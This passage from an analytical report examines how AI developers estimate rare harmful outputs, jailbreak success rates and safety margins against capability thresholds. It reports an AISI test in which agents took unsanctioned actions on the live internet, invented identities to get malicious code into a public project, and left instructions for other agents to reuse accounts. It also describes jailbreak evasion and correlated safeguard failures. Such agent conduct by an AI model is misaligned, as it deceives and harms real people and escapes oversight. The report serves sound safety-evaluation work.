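For the worst prompt, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But if the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000.

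The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is. The straight-line method underestimated the risk from the worst prompt 34% of the time, and the normal distribution did so 72% of the time. Suppose a developer can tolerate a worst prompt that produces harmful output 1 time in 1,000. A forecast of 1 in 2,400 would not allow for a tenfold error, so the developer might require a forecast of 1 in 10,000. If large errors are underestimates as often as errors in general, the true rate would still exceed the limit in up to about one case in ten.

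The probability of one exact sentence is only a proxy for harm, since a model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time they were right about when the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half. The researchers also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options under different developer instructions, though only on artificial multiple-choice questions.

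None of these experiments went beyond 500,000 queries. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That may be right, but the forecast would depend on a part of the curve that nobody has checked.

### Much rarer outputs in much smaller models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier studied far smaller probabilities in models with only one to four layers. Wu and Hilton always took the model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness came from the input. They targeted tokens that a model would produce between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, but limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

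Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. If testers make an input 1,000 times more likely, each hit counts as a thousandth of a hit. A second approach fits a distribution to the numbers inside the model. One version splits each internal state into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the more accurate of the two.

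But importance sampling has to find some inputs that trigger the output. When it finds none, its estimate is zero, which is the most dangerous error it can make. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted such estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare output in stages. If one in ten internal states passes each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

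The new method matched or beat the strongest older one when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, the older recombination method could do better, because its estimates tended to be too high. A developer might reasonably prefer that bias in a safety case, but should measure it so that reviewers know how much of the margin comes from the method. All of this work concerns single tokens from small models, so it is further from practical use than the method of Jones and colleagues.

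### Conversations instead of single prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and live prompts come from the same distribution. They did not study users who change their approach after a refusal. Even repeating the same prompt can work, because the model's answers vary randomly. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 2,400, sending it 2,400 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Most attackers have better options than repetition, such as approaching the subject gradually.

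Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes the basic question of a safety test as "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" A test with a single prompt leaves out everything a user might say next. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and react to each answer. The tested model fails if any of its responses in the conversation is inappropriate.

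This standard is stricter than it may sound because small chances of failure add up over many turns. The chance of failure on each turn may also rise as the conversation goes on, since each message can build on the model's earlier compliance.

Cisco, which sells security products, compared the two kinds of test on 15 models, using 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations. These are some of the attack success rates in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

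| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% | 2.6 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 0.5 |

The ratios range from 0.5 to 9, so a developer cannot multiply a single-prompt result by a standard factor. Nova Micro did better in conversations, so a conversation test does not replace a single-prompt test either. Results also depend on settings. Turning on reasoning cut Grok's conversation rate to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) says Cisco found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of difference.

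These rates apply to attacks, which are a small part of ordinary traffic. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack like Cisco's, 100 million conversations would include 1,000 attacks. Of those, 36 would succeed at Claude Opus 4.6's single-prompt rate and 162 at its conversation rate. The one-in-100,000 share is a guess, and the actual share could rise quickly if a successful method spread.

### Agents and the 122 runs

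An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. If each step independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, a 500-step task has about a 0.5% chance, and about 5,000 of a million such tasks would cause harm. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes a test from the Swiss university EPFL in which an automated attacker split harmful goals into innocent-looking requests. Across 176 scenarios, some agents completed about twice as many harmful tasks as in single-prompt tests.

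Agents can also cause harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 runs the agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

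Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which suits small counts better than the simple standard error formula.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

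The overall figure depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, it would have been about 21%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If this made the 122 runs only as informative as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would widen to about 4% to 18%.

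Even a perfect interval would apply only to the test conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. Agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The public could not buy the models in these configurations.

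It would therefore be wrong to multiply 8.2% by a million ordinary agent tasks and predict 82,000 incidents. We also can't reduce the figure by a standard amount to account for the missing safeguards, because AISI's runs do not show how many of these actions the classifiers would have stopped. The runs do show that the behaviour can occur without anyone requesting it, which refutes any claim that these models would never do it. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

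### Copies that fail together

The agents that reused another agent's accounts illustrate a wider problem. Copies of a model have the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, and many of them may read the same web page or receive the same faulty update.

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an agent, and each has a one in a million chance of taking a harmful action on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one will fail each day, and the developer will soon notice and can look for the cause. If they all fail together, there will be a million failures on one day in a million and none on any other day. Both cases average one failure a day, so a limit on the average rate gives little protection against a single event too large for anyone to contain. The developer also needs to limit how many copies can fail at once, for example by giving an update to a few of them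 first.

Like related test questions, runs with a shared cause of failure tell testers less than independent ones. If m runs share an environment and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n runs are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 1,000 runs in batches of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 92. A clean result would then support a failure rate below about 3%, whereas 1,000 independent runs would support 0.3%.

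### Learning from real use

Developers can make their tests more realistic by taking prompts from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes removing identifying details from past conversations and having a new model continue them. For agents, another model imitates the responses of the original tools, but inconsistencies in the imitation may reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Tests can overstate a failure rate as well as understate it. OpenAI found that models prone to thinking about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

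OpenAI uses auditor agents to search for failures too rare to appear in ordinary traffic, changing the task after each attempt. An auditor can show that a failure exists, but the share of its attempts that succeed doesn't measure how often normal users would encounter the failure. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that searching directly for bad prompts may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

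After deployment, developers can check for signs that a forecast was wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live queries and updating the forecast as it rises. Monitoring can also find harms that tests missed. For example, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that having Claude assess its own conversations revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But very rare harms are hard to count this way. If a monitor wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, then 100 million requests with 100 harmful answers will produce about 100,000 false alarms, and someone has to find the real cases among them.

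## Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

A developer whose test results fall close to a capability threshold can keep testing until the answer is clear or add the stronger protections before then. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections that it wasn't sure the model needed. OpenAI made a similar choice two months later for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Both companies were worried about biological weapons. That summer, the European Union's code of practice asked developers of the most advanced models to keep a safety margin and report it.

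### Why Anthropic did not wait

The threshold was Anthropic's level 3 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic measures this help against what people could do with the tools available in 2023.

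Anthropic's policy required level 3 protections for any model that had reached the threshold. When it announced the decision, Anthropic explained that the requirement also applied if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below it. The rule therefore does not require proof that a model is dangerous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic began work on the protections in anticipation of future models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

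Anthropic uses two kinds of test. A model that fails a "rule-out" test is presumably below the threshold, and one that passes a much harder "rule-in" test has presumably crossed it. Some results fall between the two. Here are four results for Claude Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic assessed alongside it.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
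|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1, best of five tries | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, five tries | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 72% | 64% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Uplift in a planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |

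The results for Claude Opus 4 conflict. It passed the rule-in mark on one virology task and scored far below the mark on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considers the grading of those questions unreliable. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the models for three days and found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

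Anthropic's chief scientist said publicly that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists create a bioweapon (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

### The planning trial

Anthropic's planning trial was a human uplift experiment in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

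The control group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. That is an uplift of about 2.5 (63 divided by 25). The highest acceptable uplift, 2.8, corresponds to a score of 70% when the control group scores 25%. The group with Claude was only 7 points below that, a little over half the 13-point uncertainty in each score.

Anthropic does not define the "plus or minus" figure. It could be the spread among participants, the standard error of the mean, or a 95% margin of error. The table gives a rough 95% range for the uplift under each reading, calculated on a log scale and assuming nine people per group.

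| Meaning of "plus or minus" | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among participants | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

For Claude Opus 4, every range extends past 2.8, so Anthropic was right that this trial could not rule out level 3, although the measured uplift was in the acceptable range. Even under the most favourable reading, the groups would have needed about 13 times as many people, or nearly 120 each, to bring the top of the range down to 2.8.

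Claude Sonnet 4 is a harder case because Anthropic released it with level 2 protections although it scored above the rule-out mark on both virology tasks, and its range stays below 2.8 only under the most favourable reading. The trial participants also used an early version that was probably less capable than the finished model. Anthropic based its decision on all the evidence, including Deloitte's finding that the model was clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4. That judgment may well have been correct, but the trial had not shown that it was.

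The danger mark was five times the control group's score of 25%, which is 125%, so no model could have reached it in this trial, however dangerous. The ratio also depends as much on the control group as on the model. If the control group had scored 15%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 4.2. Anthropic took its marks from an analysis of real-world risk and applied similar ones to the planning exercise, which it considered a much weaker test than a real attempt. It regarded this as cautious, because a real attacker also needs materials, laboratory skill and persistence. All the participants' plans contained critical failures.

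### What the caution cost

The level 3 protections included classifiers that check requests and answers for weapons-related content, a reward programme for people who find ways around them, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The protections added computing costs and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

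A developer might have good reason to pay for protections without proof that its model is dangerous. Suppose the protections cost $10 million, and releasing a truly dangerous model without them would cause $1 billion of harm on average. If the protections prevent nearly all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1%. If they prevent half of it, the chance must exceed 2%. With these figures, a developer that waited until the danger was more likely than not would wait too long. Nobody knows the real figures, but they would have to be very different to justify waiting for proof.

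After moving up a level, Anthropic still had to show that Claude Opus 4 was below level 4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. The tests for this were less developed. One set of questions about unusual biology had no clear pass mark. The organisation that wrote it expected human experts to score about 10%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 45%. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already scored 41%, but treated the comparison as weak evidence. It also warned that models can cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small increases.

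### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI based its decision about ChatGPT agent on a series of small improvements. Its threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the system could do this. But earlier models had been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. OpenAI reasoned that several improvements might together take a model past the threshold even if each looked minor. For example, five successive improvements of 10% compound to 61%.

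The test results were mixed here too. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on questions about faulty virology experiments. It did better than them at correcting laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version without refusal training. They thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgment, and the system made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts thought the real threat was a persistent novice with resources.

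OpenAI called its test results a lower bound. It also said that its confidence intervals might be too narrow because they didn't account for chance in which questions were on the test.

According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI employee said that releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit working on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as a precautionary approach that other developers could copy. OpenAI then gave the same rating to gpt-5-thinking, its next major reasoning model.

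Anthropic and OpenAI acted on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic had a measurement of uplift and had published the level it considered acceptable, so outsiders can work out how close the model was to that level and argue about it. OpenAI relied on a trend and expert opinion, so readers cannot make the same comparison. OpenAI's reasoning does have the advantage of considering several models together, rather than testing one model against its predecessor.

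A drawback of ratings of this kind is that a company that treats a model as highly capable no longer has to find out whether it is, and may have less reason to pay for the expensive trials needed to do so. Few companies were running such trials anyway. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic got credit for one.

### A trial in a real laboratory

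In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do physical laboratory work, which is harder than writing a plan for it. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

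The participants worked on their own for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

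| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

On the main measure, the success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The difference in the cell-growing task was close to statistical significance, and the group with models finished that task about six days sooner.

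After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. The language models seem to have helped people start and get further, but not finish more often within eight weeks.

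The participants' opinions were consistent with these results. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. During the study, people who used the models came to see them as less helpful, while people who didn't have them came to think they were missing more help. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes.

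### Was the caution warranted?

If this trial had existed in May 2025, Anthropic would have had a better argument for waiting. The most plausible uplift in the laboratory was much smaller than the uplift of 2.5 in the planning trial, which suggests that measuring uplift through written plans overstates how much a model helps. Even the upper limit of the laboratory estimate, 2.62, is slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable.

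That comparison is less reassuring than it looks because Anthropic's mark applies to the whole path to a weapon, while the 1.42 is for a single task. If the gains multiplied independently over three tasks, the total would be about 2.9. There was no sign of this in the trial, where the same statistical model put the uplift for completing all three central tasks at 1.32. But the upper limit of that estimate is 2.35, and real attempts involve further steps that Hong and colleagues left out, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They also simplified some of the work.

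So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. If language models had really doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this. Suppose a reviewer thought beforehand that the models were equally likely to double the odds or to make no difference. With a 5% chance of a false positive, hearing only that the result was not significant should lower the reviewer's belief in the doubling from 50% to about 40%. (The actual counts, which slightly favoured the internet group, would lower it somewhat further.)

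The averages may also hide the people who matter most in a safety case about weapons, the rare ones who are patient, motivated and good at getting useful answers from a model. In the trial, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells, but four hours of training in using language models may not have been enough. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The models dated from mid-2025, so the results do not cover the more capable ones that followed.

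Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide before the trial's results were known. In a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the central tasks, a 2.25-fold uplift. Given such expectations, the decisions were reasonable, even though the models turned out to help less than expected in a result that came seven months after the second decision. The trial does weaken any claim that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It would support removing the protections only if the interval were much narrower and the result also held for the models people use now.

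### The European duty to keep a margin

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. The safety and security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which in practice meant those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

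Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each of the main risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must apply these tiers with a safety margin that allows for later changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment and weaknesses in the safeguards.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting the release. Anthropic's decision two months earlier fits this rule well, because the company had seen with its previous model that it was nearing the threshold and had the protections ready.

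Under Measure 7.2, signatories must report their margins to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market, as part of a detailed justification for going ahead. They must also send at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

But these measures do not set the size of the margin, and a signatory may express its estimate of a risk in words such as "moderate", which makes it hard to subtract a margin. The requirement for measurable tiers helps, since a developer can at least state how far a test score is from the next tier. The code leaves it to the developer, in the first instance, to decide whether that distance is large enough.

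### How companies describe their margins

Company documents use the idea in different ways. Google has alert thresholds and a safety buffer. Anthropic's planning trial had an explicit acceptable uplift, but no rule about how far below it a result had to be or how certain the company had to be. METR publishes a template for company frameworks based on the code. The November version (METR, 2025) calls for tests with "appropriate safety margins", and "appropriate" is also the code's word. A company could meet the template by copying that phrase without choosing a number.

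Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company has gone further, because signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish only summarised versions, where necessary (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial edition by one of the code's vice-chairs). Signing the code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance.

An outside review found that OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no explicit link to its capability thresholds, so a margin below a threshold is weak evidence about the chance of harm. Epoch AI found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge quickly became too easy. Models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023 but later clearly exceeded them. Once a test is too easy, a company needs a harder one or a trial with people to demonstrate a margin.

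The Commission's powers to check compliance began on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from a website that tracks the law, lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the possible measures. These powers could do more to improve margins than the code's wording does, because the AI Office can ask a company how it arrived at its margin and test the model itself. When an official accepts or rejects a particular justification, that decision also gives "appropriate" a definite meaning.

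### Flexible margins or stated numbers?

A single European safety margin would be a bad idea at present. Aircraft designers can share a factor of 1.5 because they all measure loads and strength in the same units. AI developers measure biological risk by the uplift in a trial, cyber risk by the number of exercises a model solves, and autonomy by the length of the tasks it can complete, so a factor of 1.5 would mean something different on each scale. The tests also change every few months. A margin written into the code in 2025 might have referred to a benchmark that is now too easy for every leading model, and companies would have had an incentive to choose whichever scale made the margin easiest to meet.

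Flexibility also lets a developer respond to evidence that no formula covered. OpenAI based its decision about ChatGPT agent on a pattern across several models, and Anthropic gave weight to conflicting results from very different tests. A company bound only by a numerical rule might have released Claude Opus 4 with weaker protections because 2.53 was less than 2.8.

The same example is also the best argument for using numbers. If a developer requires only the average uplift to be below 2.8, both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 pass. If it requires the top of the 95% range to be below 2.8, Claude Opus 4 fails under every reading of the data and Claude Sonnet 4 passes under only one. Either rule is a defensible interpretation of "appropriate". A company that chooses between them after seeing the results can justify almost any decision, and commercial pressure will usually favour the more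 lenient rule.

The AI Office could reconcile these positions by letting each company choose its own scale and margin, and requiring it to record them before testing, along with the level of confidence it will demand. Building codes similarly set different factors for different kinds of load, but tell the engineer which to use before the design begins. A company could still be more cautious than its own rule requires, as Anthropic was, but it would have to explain in its report any decision to be less cautious.

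This would not require a new law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and may issue guidance on its key concepts in the meantime. Signatories can withdraw at any time, which limits how much the Office can demand, though they would then have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

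## Margins after a model has passed its threshold

A model can pass a capability threshold even if its developer set a careful margin below it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the safety case then has to rest on safeguards. The developer has to show that the safeguards can withstand threats more severe than those they will face, including any harmful action the model takes unprompted. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had to make that argument for leading models.

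### Two models past their thresholds

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model, released as GPT-6 Astra, was the company's first at that level. A model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

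Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, Astra also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

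OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refuses harmful requests, classifiers check for abuse while it works, and later checks look for patterns of misuse. Accounts that look risky face stricter limits. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first, and more defenders would get them later.

On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a person who tried ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. They would still have to get past the classifiers. To state a margin, OpenAI would also have to say how long an attacker needs to get past all the safeguards together and how much risk it is willing to accept, and the announcement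 gives neither figure.

Stronger safeguards have drawbacks, just as extra metal adds weight to an aircraft. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has passed one threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the next. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first threshold covers known weapons and is essentially the level 3 threshold that Anthropic could not rule out Claude Opus 4 had reached. The second covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of world-leading specialists. The main obstacle to making such weapons is now the scarcity of these specialists, who number perhaps a few hundred.

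The safety case for such a model needs two kinds of margin. Anthropic has to show that its safeguards are strong enough for known weapons, but it can still argue that the model is not capable enough for novel ones. If that second argument is wrong, the existing safeguards would offer some protection. However, a margin that is ample against a lone amateur may be too small against a team with millions of dollars, because the team can search much longer for a way around the safeguards.

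### From an attacker's effort to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could calculate a margin in its safeguards. The paper's hypothetical developer accepts that its model could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

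Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each member spends getting around the safeguards and how many requests they get answered. It grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues want its members to have proven skill, at least the resources a novice would have, and large payments for success. Members should not own shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the safeguards to pass.

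Some safeguards, such as account bans, need a separate test. If the developer kept banning red-team accounts, the team would spend its time opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer therefore only tells members when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and the developer uses that measurement to decide how much time to add.

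The developer then works out how the lost time changes an attacker's chance of success. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards they take

r/Q + E(r) days

where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. After this longer period, the attacker has the same chance of success that the unprotected model would have given after r/Q days. Many people will give up before then. The developer estimates how long attackers are willing to persist, averages the chance of success over all of them, and calculates

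added risk = a × D × (average chance of success with the safeguarded model − average chance with no model)

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one.

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, a success causes $1 billion of damage, and attackers persist for 60 days on average. For every 30 days of work, the chance of success rises by 1 percentage point with the unprotected model and by 0.2 points with no model. If the red team needs two days to evade the safeguards for every day's worth of useful answers, the safeguards triple the time an attack takes. The developer's limit is $100 million of added expected damage a year.

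| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected damage a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.4% | $80 million | None |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | $400 million | $320 million |
| Safeguards double the time | 1% | $200 million | $120 million |
| Safeguards triple the time | 0.67% | $133 million | $53 million |

The developer in this invented example can state its margin in several ways. The added risk is $47 million below the limit. The safeguards triple the time, when a factor of about 2.2 would have been enough. The number of attempts could rise from 20 a year to about 37 before the added risk reached the limit. The last figure is the most useful when the developer is unsure how many attackers there are, as it usually is.

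Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values, but that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

The model counts only the attacker's time, which already looks doubtful because software can now do much of the searching. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached this goal in October with an automated system, which it had compared with the bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. This gives the developer a better measure of its safeguards. But an attacker with a similar system could pay for computation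 instead of spending weeks on the search, and E(r) would then be much smaller than the value a human red team had measured.

### A margin measured in months

The red team's result describes the safeguards on the day of the test. Somebody may later discover and publish a universal jailbreak, a method that turns almost any question the model refuses into one it answers. E(r) could then fall almost to zero for everyone at once.

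Clymer and colleagues simulate this worst case. Harm is delayed because novices need weeks or months to act on what they learn. In their simulation, the risk passes the limit three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer would correct a dangerous deployment by repairing the safeguards or, if that fails, restricting access. It promises to do so within one month, which leaves a margin of two months.

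The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the developer can respond only after discovering it. A developer that takes ten weeks to notice the jailbreak and four more to respond misses the three-month window. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue throughout deployment, with testers also searching the internet and black markets for new jailbreak methods.

A real case suggests that a weakness can go unnoticed for many months. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though the risk stayed at "low". The gap was not necessarily as serious as a universal jailbreak, but it lasted almost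 four times as long as the whole period in the simulation.

The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak does not attract more attackers. It could easily attract them, which would shorten the three months.

A one-month response comes too late if a few answers are enough to cause serious harm, or if the harm follows within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work. A model that can break into protected systems without human guidance may well pose such a threat, so the safeguards for Astra have to work while an attack is under way. OpenAI uses classifiers that read the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised.

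### When safeguards fail together

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose an attack has to get past three of them, and each misses 1 attack in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss 1 attack in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all three. That shared cause lets through 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 attack in 1,000. The other misses are still independent and add less than one in a million (0.009³). The combined failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than simple multiplication gives, although each safeguard still misses only 1% of attacks.

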